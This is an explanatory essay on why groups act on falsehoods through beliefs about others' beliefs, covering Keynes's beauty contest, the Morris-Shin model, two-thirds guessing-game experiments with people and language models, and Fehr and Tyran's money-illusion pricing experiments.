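# Why groups that know the truth still act on a falsehood: beliefs about other people's errors in markets, experiments and AI populations

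## Knowing a fact and acting on what others believe about it

Sometimes every member of a group knows the right answer and the group still acts on a wrong one, because each member expects the others to. The best-known account of how this can happen is in Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), which compares professional investors to newspaper readers in a contest to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the entrant whose picks come closest to the average preferences of all the entrants. An entrant who wants to win has to predict what average opinion expects average opinion to be, because the other entrants are also setting their own tastes aside. Keynes called this the third degree, and believed that some people practise the fourth, fifth and higher degrees.

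A share comes closer to having a correct value than a pretty face does. In Keynes's example, an investor believes that the income from a share justifies a value of 30, but also that the market will value it at 20 in three months. Paying 25 for it now would not be sensible, even if the investor is right about the 30. The 30 is the share's fundamental value, meaning what an asset is worth from its expected payments alone, leaving resale aside. Likewise, if the market will soon pay 40 for a share worth 30, buying at 35 makes sense, and enough buyers doing this can produce a bubble, a sustained price above fundamental value.

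Keynes attributed this behaviour to the way investment markets work, with shares traded and repriced every day, and said it was "not the outcome of a wrong-headed propensity". He thought professionals could play the game among themselves, without any fools taking part. He compared it to Old Maid, a card game whose loser ends up holding one unwanted card, which people can enjoy even though "all the players know that it is the Old Maid which is circulating".

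It is puzzling that anyone takes a card that everybody knows is worthless. Keynes doubted that patient investors, who ignore the crowd and buy at fundamental value, would usually outweigh the game-players, though he accepted that such investors exist and that the balance between the two groups matters a great deal. Patient investors should get rich at the crowd's expense and push the price back to fundamental value, but long-term forecasting is harder than guessing the crowd's next move. An investor who means to wait out the swings also needs large reserves and can't safely borrow much. If he manages other people's money, a committee will call him rash when he succeeds and show little mercy when he fails.

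### Beliefs about beliefs

A first-order belief is a belief about the fact itself, such as that the share is worth 30. A higher-order belief is a belief about what others believe. A second-order belief is about others' first-order beliefs, a third-order belief is about their second-order beliefs, and so on.

Everyday life often depends on beliefs about what other people believe. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), a waiter spills gravy on a guest's white silk gown. He knows he is at fault, and he can see from her glare that she knows it too. He still says "It was my fault." She learns nothing new about the spill, but he can now be sure she knows that he knows he is at fault.

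A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it. For example, every student in a class may know that the instructor will be late but suppose that nobody else has heard. Common knowledge also requires that everyone knows that everyone knows the fact, and so on without end. If one student tells the whole class that the instructor will be late, the fact becomes common knowledge, although nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

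The difference between knowing a fact and knowing that others know it changes what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an old puzzle about a picnic where some of the diners have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each diner sees every face but her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, and that he will keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped her face. Suppose only Ada and Ben are messy. Each can see the other, so both already knew that someone was messy. But Ada didn't know whether Ben knew, because if her own face were clean, Ben would have seen only clean faces. After the announcement, she can reason that if she is clean, Ben will realise he is the messy one and wipe his face at the first ring. He doesn't, so she concludes that she is messy too and wipes her face at the second ring. Ben reasons the same way about her and wipes his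 at the same time. With more messy diners, it takes as many rings as there are messy faces. Without the announcement nobody ever wipes, even though everybody already knows the announced fact when two or more faces are messy.

Mutual knowledge of the truth doesn't stop people from misjudging one another. It also doesn't remove strategic uncertainty, which means not knowing what others will do even when one knows the facts and the rules.

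### Moving with the others or against them

Misjudging other people matters only when their actions affect one's own best choice. Actions are strategic complements when each agent gains by moving its action in the same direction as the others' actions. In a crowded restaurant, for example, people have to talk louder when the other tables do. Actions are strategic substitutes when each agent gains by moving in the opposite direction, as at a shared dinner, where there is less reason to bring another dish if the other guests bring more food.

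The terms come from *Multimarket Oligopoly*, by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, which studies competition between firms. Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, point out that price competition often involves complements, since a firm whose rivals cut their prices often has reason to cut too, while quantity competition typically involves substitutes. Purchases of an asset are complements if one person's purchase gives the next person a reason to buy, and substitutes if it gives the next person a reason to sell. For Keynes's investors, purchases were complements, at least over three months.

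### A rule for mixing truth and expectation

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, wrote down a small model that turns the beauty contest into arithmetic. Each agent picks a number. She wants it close to the true value of something, and she also wants it close to the numbers that everyone else picks. A simple version of the penalty, used by Hellwig and Veldkamp, in *Knowing What Others Know*, puts weight 1 − r on the squared distance from the truth and weight r on the squared distance from the average action. The choice that makes the expected penalty smallest is

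a = (1 − r) × truth + r × (expected average action)

where "truth" stands for the agent's best estimate of it. The number r, between 0 and 1, measures how much the others matter. At r = 0 she can ignore them. In the newspaper contest r is effectively 1, and the faces themselves have dropped out.

The expected average action needs explaining in its turn. The other agents use the same rule, so an agent who wants to predict their average has to ask what they believe the truth is (a second-order belief, with weight 1 − r inside their rule) and what they expect the average to be (with weight r). That last expectation unfolds in the same way, and so does the next. Write B₁ for the agent's first-order belief, B₂ for her second-order belief, and so on. The result is

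a = (1 − r) × (B₁ + r·B₂ + r²·B₃ + r³·B₄ + …)

The weights add up to one, so the action is a weighted average of beliefs of every order. With r = 0.9, the agent's own belief about the fact has a weight of 0.10, her belief about what others believe has a weight of 0.09, and beliefs of the third order and higher share the remaining 0.81.

If the truth is common knowledge, every term in the bracket equals the truth, and so does the action. Morris and Shin note that everyone acting on the truth is then the equilibrium, meaning that each agent's action is the best reply to the others'. It is also the best outcome for the group. But mutual knowledge guarantees only that B₁ equals the truth.

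Take a concrete case with r = 0.9. Everyone believes, correctly, that the value is 100. Everyone also believes, correctly, that the others believe it is 100. But each person thinks the others haven't realised how well informed the group is, so third-order and higher beliefs all sit at 50. The action is then

0.10 × 100 + 0.09 × 100 + 0.81 × 50 = 0.19 × 100 + 0.81 × 50 = 59.5

Everyone acts on 59.5, even though everyone is right about the value and about what the others think it is. The first mistake is in what each person thinks the others believe about other people's beliefs, and it is enough to move the whole group most of the way to 50. Each person expects the rest to act on 55, so they will all be mildly surprised that the average is higher.

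Deeper agreement brings the group's action closer to the truth, but slowly. If the first ten orders of belief are right and only the eleventh and above are at 50, the group acts on about 83. The first 38 orders have to be right for the group to get within one point of the truth, though at r = 0.5 six are enough. Nobody reasons through 38 levels in practice, and level-k models, in which a level-0 player acts without strategy and each higher level best-responds to the level below, end the chain after a few steps. But in this calculation, much of the action can depend on the highest orders of belief, which nobody can check.

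Morris and Shin show that such lopsided beliefs can arise without any irrationality. Each agent sees a private signal about the value and a public signal that everyone knows everyone has seen. Both contain some random error. Suppose the public signal reads 50, an agent's private signal reads 100, and private signals are nine times as precise as the public one (precision is one divided by the variance of the error). Her best estimate of the value is 95. When she estimates what others believe, she can't see their private signals, and the public signal is the only one she knows they share. Her second-order estimate therefore falls to 90.5, her third-order estimate to about 86, and later ones approach 50. With r = 0.9 she acts on about 74, more than twenty points below her own estimate of the value.

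Morris and Shin call this overreaction to public information. They concluded, uncomfortably for central banks, that a somewhat more precise public announcement can leave the group worse off. In their model this requires r above one half and private information much more precise than public information; at r = 0.9, it must be more than twelve and a half times as precise. These conditions are narrow, and the policy lesson has met resistance, including a reply subtitled *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*. The dispute is about when publishing more does harm, and its outcome doesn't affect the formula for how agents weigh their beliefs.

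### When a few people really do err

In the 59.5 example, people acted on a falsehood because they had false beliefs about other people. This can also happen when their beliefs are true, if some of the others really are mistaken.

Let a tenth of the agents err by 1, so that they act on 101 when the right number is 100. The other nine-tenths know the right number, know about the erring tenth, and choose their best reply. Call the average error of the whole group e. Under the rule, each agent who knows the truth will shade her action by r × e. The average error therefore has to satisfy

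e = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × r × e, which gives e = 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9r)

At r = 0.9, the average error is about 0.53. The erring tenth alone would put the average off by 0.10. The others respond by moving 0.09, which raises the average error to 0.18, so they move to 0.16, and so on until the average settles. By then, the people who know the truth account for about four-fifths of the group's error.

Substitutes correspond to a negative r. Morris and Shin state their rule for r between 0 and 1 and use a slightly different formula for substitutes, but the two formulas agree once actions are measured on the same scale, so the comparison is fair.

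| | Complements (r = 0.9) | Others don't matter (r = 0) | Substitutes (r = −0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the nine-tenths who know the truth | +0.47 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Average error of the whole group | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.055 |
| What the mistake costs an agent who errs | 0.28 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

When actions are substitutes, the informed agents adjust slightly in the opposite direction to the error and cancel almost half of the damage. When actions are complements, the same people with the same knowledge make the damage more than five times as large.

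The economists John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman developed this idea in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985) and applied it to macroeconomics in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989). They asked whether "sophisticated" or "naive" agents have the larger effect on an economy relative to their numbers, and found that naive agents do under strategic complementarity. Bomfim (2000), in *Heterogeneous Forecasts and Aggregate Dynamics*, quantified this in a model of the business cycle. Some agents in the model forecast by a simple rule of thumb, while the rest understand the whole economy, including how the simple forecasters think. With strong enough complementarity, even a small share of rule-of-thumb forecasters made swings in output last longer than that share alone would explain, because the sophisticated agents had to forecast what the simple ones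 would do. Camerer and Fehr (2006), in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, make the same point about games in general, where players who think hard can "mimic or erase" the effects of those who hardly think.

The bottom row of the table is a second effect, one that Fehr and Tyran stress. The cost there is the extra penalty an erring agent pays compared with her best reply. Under complements everyone else has moved towards her, so her mistake costs about a quarter of what it would under substitutes. If people correct mistakes only when the mistakes hurt, complements will also leave more of them uncorrected. (This is an argument about incentives; the experiments that compare complements with substitutes are a separate matter.)

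The result in this example depends on errors that lean in one direction. If half of the erring tenth aimed too high and half too low by the same amount, the average error would be zero and nobody else would have anything to respond to. Fehr and Tyran accept that random mistakes roughly cancel, but argue that most of the well-documented ones aren't random. In a companion paper, *Rational Expectations in the Aggregate* (1989), Haltiwanger and Waldman assume that expectations are right for the group as a whole but not for each member. They find that the outcome still typically differs from the fully rational one, and differs more when the interaction between agents is more strongly reinforcing. The exact cancellation in the example may be partly due to the straight-line rule used here.

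Now suppose the tenth of the group who were wrong learn the right number, but nobody else finds out. Everyone still believes that a tenth of the group is off by 1, and that everyone else believes this too. Everyone then acts 0.47 too high. Correcting every real mistake has reduced the average error from 0.53 to 0.47, and the rest will remain until people learn that the mistakes are gone.

Substitutes dampen errors when people have a roughly accurate idea of what the others are doing, but they give no protection against imagined errors of this sort. If r = −0.9 in the earlier example, with third-order and higher beliefs at 50, everyone again chooses 59.5. Each person thinks the others expect a crowd at 50 and will overshoot to 145 to offset it, so she chooses a lower number to offset them.

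### Three reasons for the same wrong number

Suppose three people each choose 60 when the right number is 100. The first made an arithmetic error. The second had no way of knowing the number, saw that everyone else had chosen 60, and took that as evidence. The third worked out 100 and is sure of it, but chose 60 because she expected the others to choose about 60 and wanted to be close to them. An observer who sees only their choices can't tell these people apart. If they had started with higher numbers, all three might count as conforming, which means changing one's answer towards that of a group.

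The arithmetic slip is an example of confusion, which is an agent's own failure to understand the task or calculate the value. An agent would remain confused even if no one else were involved.

People who copy others because they don't know the truth are learning from them, which can be sensible. It can also go badly wrong, as in information cascades, where people copy earlier choices and never reveal their own information. Morris and Shin distinguish their model from this literature. Useful private information is wasted in both cases, but someone who learns from the crowd changes her mind about the fact, while an agent in the beauty contest keeps her belief and acts differently.

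The cases that follow are about the woman who is sure the number is 100 but plays 60. Two changes to the situation would distinguish her from others who play 60. The first is to tell each of the three, privately and reliably, that the number is 100. The copier switches to 100 if she only wanted to be accurate, and the bad calculator switches if arithmetic was her only problem, but the woman who already knew still plays 60. The second is to replace the other participants with computer programs that always act on 100, and to tell her so. She then switches to 100 immediately, while someone who has misunderstood the task plays as before.

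A public announcement of the number might work on her too, since it can make the fact common knowledge, but it might not be enough. She may accept that everybody has heard the number and still doubt that everybody will act on it sensibly, or that everybody trusts everybody else to. Reasoning about a game usually requires knowledge of one another's competence as well as knowledge of the fact. In one game of four moves, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the textbook solution requires the players to have third-order mutual knowledge of the game and second-order mutual knowledge of each other's rationality, and the player who moves first needs to know more than that.

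In some situations the best action doesn't depend on what opponents believe, and thinking about their beliefs can only distract. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in auctions where the best bid was simply the bidder's own value. Without any prompt about the other players, the models bid 2.67 too low on average. When prompted to consider what the others would do, they bid 3.04 too low, and when prompted to consider what the others expected them to do, they bid 3.47 too low. A model that lowers its bid because of its rivals in such an auction has misunderstood the auction, even if the bid looks strategic. Before attributing an error to beliefs about others, then, one has to check that the others' actions gave the agent a reason to deviate.

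Deviating from a known truth can be individually rational. In the group with the erring tenth and r = 0.9, an agent who knows the truth and follows the rule incurs a penalty of about 0.025. If she alone acted on the truth, her penalty would be about 0.25, and the average would hardly move. Yet if everyone acted on the truth, including the erring tenth, nobody would incur a penalty. Morris and Shin build the same conflict into their model by making the second-guessing part of the payoff zero-sum: whatever one agent gains by guessing the crowd better, others lose. The group's welfare therefore depends only on how close its actions are to the truth. Calling such behaviour "wrong" means that it is wrong about the fact or worse for the group, and need not mean that anyone in the group has made a mistake.

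## The two-thirds guessing game, played by people and by language models

Keynes's newspaper contest has no right answer, since whichever face the crowd settles on wins. The two-thirds guessing game changes the rule so that there is one. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins the prize, or splits it in a tie. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports the experiment that most later ones build on. Nagel explained that the fraction matters because an experimenter can't tell from a choice how many steps of reasoning led to it when the target is the average itself, as in Keynes's contest.

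### Why the solution is 0, and why 0 usually loses

The average can't be higher than 100, so the target can't be higher than 66.7. A guess above 66.7 is never better than 66.7 and is sometimes worse, so game theorists call it "weakly dominated". A sensible player therefore stays at or below 66.7. If she believes the others are sensible too, she can lower the ceiling to 44.4, and if she believes that they believe this of one another, to 29.6. Each round of elimination multiplies the ceiling by two-thirds and requires one more level of belief about other people's good sense. Only 0 survives every round. It is also the equilibrium, because when everybody guesses 0 they all share the prize, and a player who switches to a higher number loses her share.

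A player can understand this argument and still lose by acting on it. Suppose nine of ten players guess 30 and the tenth, who has solved the game, guesses 0. The average is 27 and the target is 18, so she misses by 18 and the others miss by 12. She would have won with a guess of 19. Her best guess is roughly two-thirds of the average she expects, which is what the earlier rule for mixing truth and expectation gives when the truth is 0 and r is two-thirds.

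Few people seem to reason down from a ceiling of 100. Level-k models start instead from a player who picks at random and so averages 50, and levels 1, 2 and 3 then guess 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. (The exact replies are slightly lower, because a player's own guess pulls the average down. In a group of 16, the reply to 50 is 32.6. Nagel found no sign that anyone bothers with this.)

A level-3 player in this model has an odd view of other people, since she thinks every one of them is at exactly level 2. Camerer, Ho and Chong replaced that assumption in 2004 with the cognitive hierarchy model. Here a player at level k believes that the others come from all the levels below hers, in the proportions in which those levels really occur. Write f(h) for the share of the population at level h and s(h) for that level's guess. The best reply, as Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026), in *Visibility Design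 and Strategic Reasoning*, set it out, is then

s(k) = (2/3) × [f(0)·s(0) + … + f(k−1)·s(k−1)] ÷ [f(0) + … + f(k−1)]

The shares of players at each level usually follow a Poisson distribution, whose shape depends only on the average level. If the average is 1.5, about 22% of the population is at level 0 and 33% at level 1. A level-2 player assumes that nobody else is at her level or above, so she thinks 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7.

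| Steps of reasoning | Ceiling after elimination | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess (average level 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 29.6 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 22.3 |

In the last column, a player with no limit on her reasoning guesses 22.3, which is also the winning number in that population. She can see that the solution is 0, but she is right to guess well above it.

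She is right only because she has an accurate picture of the others. Ebrahimi and colleagues ask what happens when people mostly notice players who think roughly as hard as they do. Suppose each level of difference between two players halves the chance that one notices the other. The deepest thinkers then behave as if the average level were 3 and guess about 16. The winning number in that group is about 21.6, so a level-3 player, who guesses 20.6, beats the deepest thinkers. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this loss a "sophistication tax".

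### What people guess

Nagel seated 15 to 18 students at a time in a large classroom, too far apart to talk. They played four rounds, and after each one they saw the guesses, the average and the target on the blackboard. The winner of each round got 20 marks, about $13. In the four sessions that used two-thirds, with 67 players, the average first guess was 36.73, so the best guess was about 25. Nobody guessed 0. Almost half the guesses were near 33 or 22, and very few players went further toward 0. About a quarter of the players were close to the best guess.

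One guess in ten was above 67. A guess of 66.7 would have done at least as well whatever those players believed about the others, so they were almost certainly confused. The true share of confused players must be higher, since a confused player can also pick a reasonable number.

The averages fell in every round, and by the fourth they were between 3.2 and 16.7, depending on the session. Nagel doubted that players were reasoning their way towards 0, because the most common guess stayed about two steps below the previous round's average throughout. A simpler account fitted better: players who had guessed too high or too low relative to the last average corrected themselves in the direction that would have paid. About 73% of the changes followed this pattern. Players could see from the blackboard what the others were doing, so they no longer had to work it out.

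Students had only a few minutes to think, so contests with longer deadlines are a better test of whether people who know the solution play it. In 1997 the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* put the game to their readers, who had a week or two to think. The top prize was a pair of business-class return tickets from London to New York or Chicago. Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999) analysed the 7,900 entries in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*. The averages were 18.91, 25.47 and 22.08, and the winning numbers were 13, 16.99 and 14.7. The most popular guesses were again 33 and 22, but there was also a peak at the equilibrium, where about 13% of the entrants guessed and lost.

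Many *Spektrum* readers explained their choice, and Nagel and colleagues randomly sampled 50 whose comments described the reasoning down to the equilibrium. Twenty-nine of them chose a higher number because of what they expected from other people, like the woman who is sure of 100 and plays 60. Most of the 29 still guessed too low. Nineteen stayed below 10, and the average guess of all 50 was 6, when 14.7 won. The other 21 chose 0 or 1. Nagel and colleagues suggest that these 21 irrationally expected everyone else to be rational, an error that psychologists call false consensus. If so, most of the 50 lost because they overestimated how well other readers would reason.

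Twenty-one *Spektrum* entrants reported running a trial with friends, relatives or school classes. Half of these entrants submitted a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of all entrants. One man ran the game online with 150 people. The winning number in his trial was 14.81, so he submitted 14.2 and narrowly missed the prize. More theory would not have helped him, because the theoretical solution is 0.

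The right guess also depends on who is playing. When Nagel and colleagues collected results from groups of game theorists, between 20% and 40% of the guesses were 0. A very low number is a much better guess in those groups than among newspaper readers.

In the standard game, the solution lies at the edge of the permitted range, so mistakes can only push the average up instead of cancelling out. In *The strategic environment effect in beauty contest games*, Hanaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2019) put the solution inside the range and compared complements with substitutes. Earlier experiments had found that people stray further from equilibrium under complements, but critics pointed out that they used only a few players. Hanaki and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in groups of five or more.

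### Can't go further, or won't?

A student who guesses 33 may be unable to reason another step, or she may think the others won't. Changing her opponents helps to distinguish these explanations. *Beliefs and Endogenous Cognitive Levels* (Agranov, Schotter and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which undergraduates played against one another, graduate students trained in such games, or computers that picked numbers at random. Those who faced the graduate students reasoned significantly further than those who faced fellow undergraduates, so some students who guess 33 against their classmates can reason further but choose not to. The games against computers checked ability separately from beliefs about other people. Players knew the computers chose at random, so anyone who understood the rules should have guessed a little under 33.

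*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) builds a theory around this distinction. In its model, a player keeps reasoning as long as another step seems worth the effort, given the stakes. The model treats her beliefs about her opponent's limits separately. She may guess 33 because she reasoned no further, or because she expects a level-0 opponent. Her guess therefore shows only the minimum number of steps she can reason through. To learn more, an experimenter has to give her a reason to guess lower, as Agranov and colleagues did.

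With only two players, a player doesn't need to predict the other's guess. The target is one-third of the sum of the two guesses, which is always closer to the lower guess, so the lower guess wins. A player who chooses 0 can't lose. Grosskopf and Nagel studied this version in *The two-person beauty contest* (2008), and many people still didn't choose 0.

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) gave 72 students two such games, one with two-thirds and one with one-half. Only 6 students chose 0 in both, and only 16 chose it at least once. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, because 59 of the 72 picked the best reply when they saw everyone else's numbers in a larger game. Most of them could respond to a known set of guesses but didn't notice that 0 was safe against any guess.

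This makes the guessing game weaker evidence than its fame suggests about why people act on a falsehood they see through. If 56 of 72 students never found 0 in a game where 0 can't lose, then most people who guess 30 in a larger group probably don't know the solution, rather than knowing it and rejecting it. The *Spektrum* readers who wrote out the equilibrium and then guessed above it are much better evidence, but they were a minority in a self-selected group. Helping ordinary players would have to start with explaining the game, whereas those readers already understood it and needed better information about other people.

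### Language models, told whom they are playing

Researchers can change a language model's opponent by changing a few words in the prompt. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the game, running each model 50 times under each of three prompts, for 4,200 trials in all. The prompts differed only in whether they described the opponents as "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each model wrote out its reasoning and then a number, but did not actually play against anyone.

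Kim sorted the 28 models by whether they changed their guesses depending on the opponent, and 21 did. The median guess of those 21 was 20 against humans, 0 against other AI models and 0 against models "like you". Kim selected the 21 because they guessed lower against AI models, so the finding is that three-quarters of the models did so.

| Model | Median guess against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
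|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's o1 guessed 0 every time against AI opponents, so its 21 against humans can't come from failing to find the solution. This is the pattern you would expect from a player that knows the solution but departs from it because of the other players. The adjustment was sensible, since 21 would have been close to the winning number in Nagel's classroom, though it was too high for the newspaper contests. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 50 against every opponent looks like confusion. GPT-4.1 nano reaches 0 but makes no allowance for opponents who don't, so it would lose to almost any group of people.

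Kim calls a model's ability to change its guess depending on its opponent "self-awareness", in a functional sense that implies nothing about consciousness, and concludes that advanced models rank themselves above other AI models and other AI models above humans. However, the guessing game has been popular in classrooms for thirty years, and published accounts give the solution, the typical human guesses and often the best reply to them. A model that has learned from these accounts, and from the common claim that computers are logical, could answer about 20 for people and 0 for machines without representing itself at all.

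Kim's results mostly favour the simpler explanation, which doesn't require self-modelling. Across the 21 models, the average guess drops by 15.6 points when the opponents change from humans to other AI models, and by only 1.15 points more when they become models "like you". Kim accepts that the first drop might reflect "a general stereotype" about AI, and treats only the second as a sign of self-modelling.

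The small second drop is harder to dismiss, because it appears in the average guesses of 20 of the 21 models. (The other, o1, was already at 0.) But "like you" also implies that the players are alike. Players who think alike will probably pick the same number, and 0 is the only number that equals two-thirds of itself. A model could lower its guess for this reason without rating itself the most rational player.

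A better test would be an unfamiliar game with a different story, an unusual fraction and a solution somewhere in the middle of the range. If the gap between human and AI opponents disappeared there, the models were probably repeating what they had read. Kim acknowledges that the results may depend on the wording of the prompts. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) argues more generally that models retrieve the solutions of famous games from their training text instead of computing them, and proposes rewording the games as one check. That paper reports no experiment, so recall remains the simpler explanation but is unproven.

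The models that answered 0 would have lost if Kim's 28 models had played one another and each had given its average answer to the "other AI models" prompt. Those answers average 8.6, so the winning number would have been about 5.8, and o1's 0 would have lost to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 5.25. The models that answered 0 would have made the same mistake as the *Spektrum* readers who expected the other readers to be game theorists.

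A model's guess also doesn't always reflect the information it has about its opponents. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple classifiers to read information about opponents and hidden cards from the internal states of open-weight models, in games that included a form of poker. The models often failed to use this information, and acting on it optimally would have raised their payoffs in about 95% of games. A model that guesses 33 against humans might therefore contain a better forecast of human play than its guess suggests.

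### Larger models and repeated games

Kim collected the data in October 2025, and the newest models in the set were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Gemini 2.5 family. Teo (2026) tested the effect of size alone in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* by running the guessing game on one family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in versions from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Guesses generally fell as the models grew, up to 14 billion parameters. The 3-billion model did not fit this trend, and its guess depended heavily on how much Teo had compressed it. It guessed about 0.9 at the strongest compression and 44.5 at a milder one.

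The largest model broke the pattern and answered 44.4 almost every time. In the table of eliminations above, 44.4 is the ceiling after two rounds, so the model may have started the textbook argument, stopped early and guessed the ceiling. Larger models guess lower in only part of this family. In a comparison by Alekseenko and colleagues, which Teo cites, leading models guessed about 18 where people had guessed 37, which is consistent with the results from the smaller Qwen models.

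Teo also found that each model's guesses cluster at one or two values, while human guesses are spread over several levels. Increasing the randomness of a model's output widened the clusters but didn't produce a mix of levels. If a player faces copies of one model and they all guess 22, the target is about 15, because there are no guesses at 50 to raise it.

The word "static" in Teo's title refers to a different game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and every token a player puts into a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. People typically give about half their tokens at first and less later. In the data Teo used, their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size, and even the largest model hardly ever gave less in a round Teo announced as the last. Teo concludes that a model's level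 of reasoning depends on the type of game and stays fixed during play. But Teo's guessing game had only one round, so this result is little evidence of how the same models would react to Nagel's blackboard.

Some evidence suggests that the claim doesn't apply to stronger models. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and two other models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against simple programs with exploitable habits. The strongest models won more often than people did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to better tracking of the opponent's moves, and a player stuck at one level couldn't track moves that way. But spotting a pattern in a single opponent's moves is a different problem from predicting a crowd's average guess when that average keeps changing.

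### What people expect from the models

Barak and Costa-Gomes also had their 72 students play the two-thirds game in groups of three for a prize of £3, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. The share of students who chose 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

Practice may explain some of this, since everyone played the human version first. In three of the four sessions, the students had already played several similar games by then, and in those sessions the drop in the average guess shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. The increase in 0s is somewhat more robust. Eleven students chose 0 against the models, and six of them said that a language model could reason its way to that answer. Four others expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize.

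The students were wrong about the models. Barak and Costa-Gomes had asked ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 to play the game a couple of months earlier, and both answered 50. The mistake didn't make the students lose, because any lower number wins against two guesses of 50. If a student chose 0, the target was 22.2, so the student missed it by 22.2 and the two opponents missed it by 27.8. Against nine opponents who guessed 50, the target would have been 30 and a guess of 0 would have lost.

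## Price setters who expect others to misread a money cut

Most people who guess too high in the two-thirds game probably haven't found the solution, so it's hard to tell from the game how much beliefs about others matter. Price-setting experiments make this easier because some participants face only computer programs that make no mistakes. Their choices show how well people find the right price when they don't have to worry about other people's mistakes.

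Suppose a central bank halves the amount of money in an economy and tells everyone in advance. If every firm halves its price, each firm sells as much as before, and its smaller income buys just as much. Some people will still see the smaller income as a loss. Economists call this mistake of treating sums of money as if they measured what the money can buy "money illusion". Fehr and Tyran (1999), in *Strategic Complementarity, Nominal Rigidity and the Non-Neutrality of Money*, imagined two fully rational firms, each wrongly believing that the other will leave its price unchanged. If prices are strategic complements, each firm then cuts its price by less than half, so prices stay too high even though neither firm has misread the money cut.

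### Four versions of one pricing game

In *Does Money Illusion Matter?* (2000, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2001), Fehr and Tyran turned this into an experiment with 130 students in Zurich. Each student played a firm in a group of four and chose a whole-number price from 1 to 30 in every round. Her earnings depended on her own price and the average price of the other three firms. Two firms in each group earned the most with fairly low prices, and the other two with higher ones.

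The students read their earnings from a printed table, with a row for each price they could choose and a column for each average price of the others. Each student also had the table for the other type of firm, and the two tables held 1,800 numbers in all. To find her best reply, a student looked for the largest number in the column for the average she expected. Most students marked the largest number in each column as soon as they had the tables. The best price never fell, and usually rose, as the others' average rose, so prices were complements.

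In equilibrium, the low-price firms charged 9 and the high-price firms 27, for an average of 18. After the groups had settled there, the experimenters publicly cut the "money supply" to a third and handed out new tables. The equilibrium prices fell in proportion, to 3 and 9, for an average of 6. Every firm earned 40 points in equilibrium before and after the cut. Changing a price cost nothing, and the students had ten minutes to study the new tables before deciding.

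A firm still did badly if it moved to the new equilibrium alone. If the others averaged 5 after the cut, a high-price firm earned 40 points by charging 9. If the others still averaged 15, it earned 3 points by charging 9 and 38 by charging 18.

Fehr and Tyran varied how the tables showed earnings. Real tables listed the points that counted towards a student's pay. Nominal tables listed those points multiplied by the others' average price, so students had to divide to recover the real points. In the nominal table, the 38 points in the example appeared as 576 and the 40 equilibrium points as 200. Someone who forgot to divide would think that everybody did better at high prices. She would still find her best reply to any average, because all the numbers in a column had the same multiplier. The nominal numbers could mislead her only when she compared columns or considered how other people would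 read them.

The experiment also varied the rivals. Some students played against three other students, and others played against three programs that always chose their best reply. Those who played against programs received a sheet showing the programs' average response to each of the 30 prices a student could choose.

| Round after the cut | Real tables, computers | Nominal tables, computers | Real tables, humans | Nominal tables, humans |
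|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | +2.0 | +3.1 | +7.1 |
| 2 | +1.0 | +1.4 | +1.7 | +6.9 |
| 5 | 0.0 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +3.9 |
| 10 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

The table shows how far the average price was from the new equilibrium of 6. Every student went straight to the right price with real tables and computer rivals, but 11.5% did with nominal tables and human rivals. With human rivals, average prices stayed significantly too high for twelve rounds under nominal tables, compared with two rounds under real tables. The delay cost groups with nominal tables 26% of their possible earnings over the first ten rounds.

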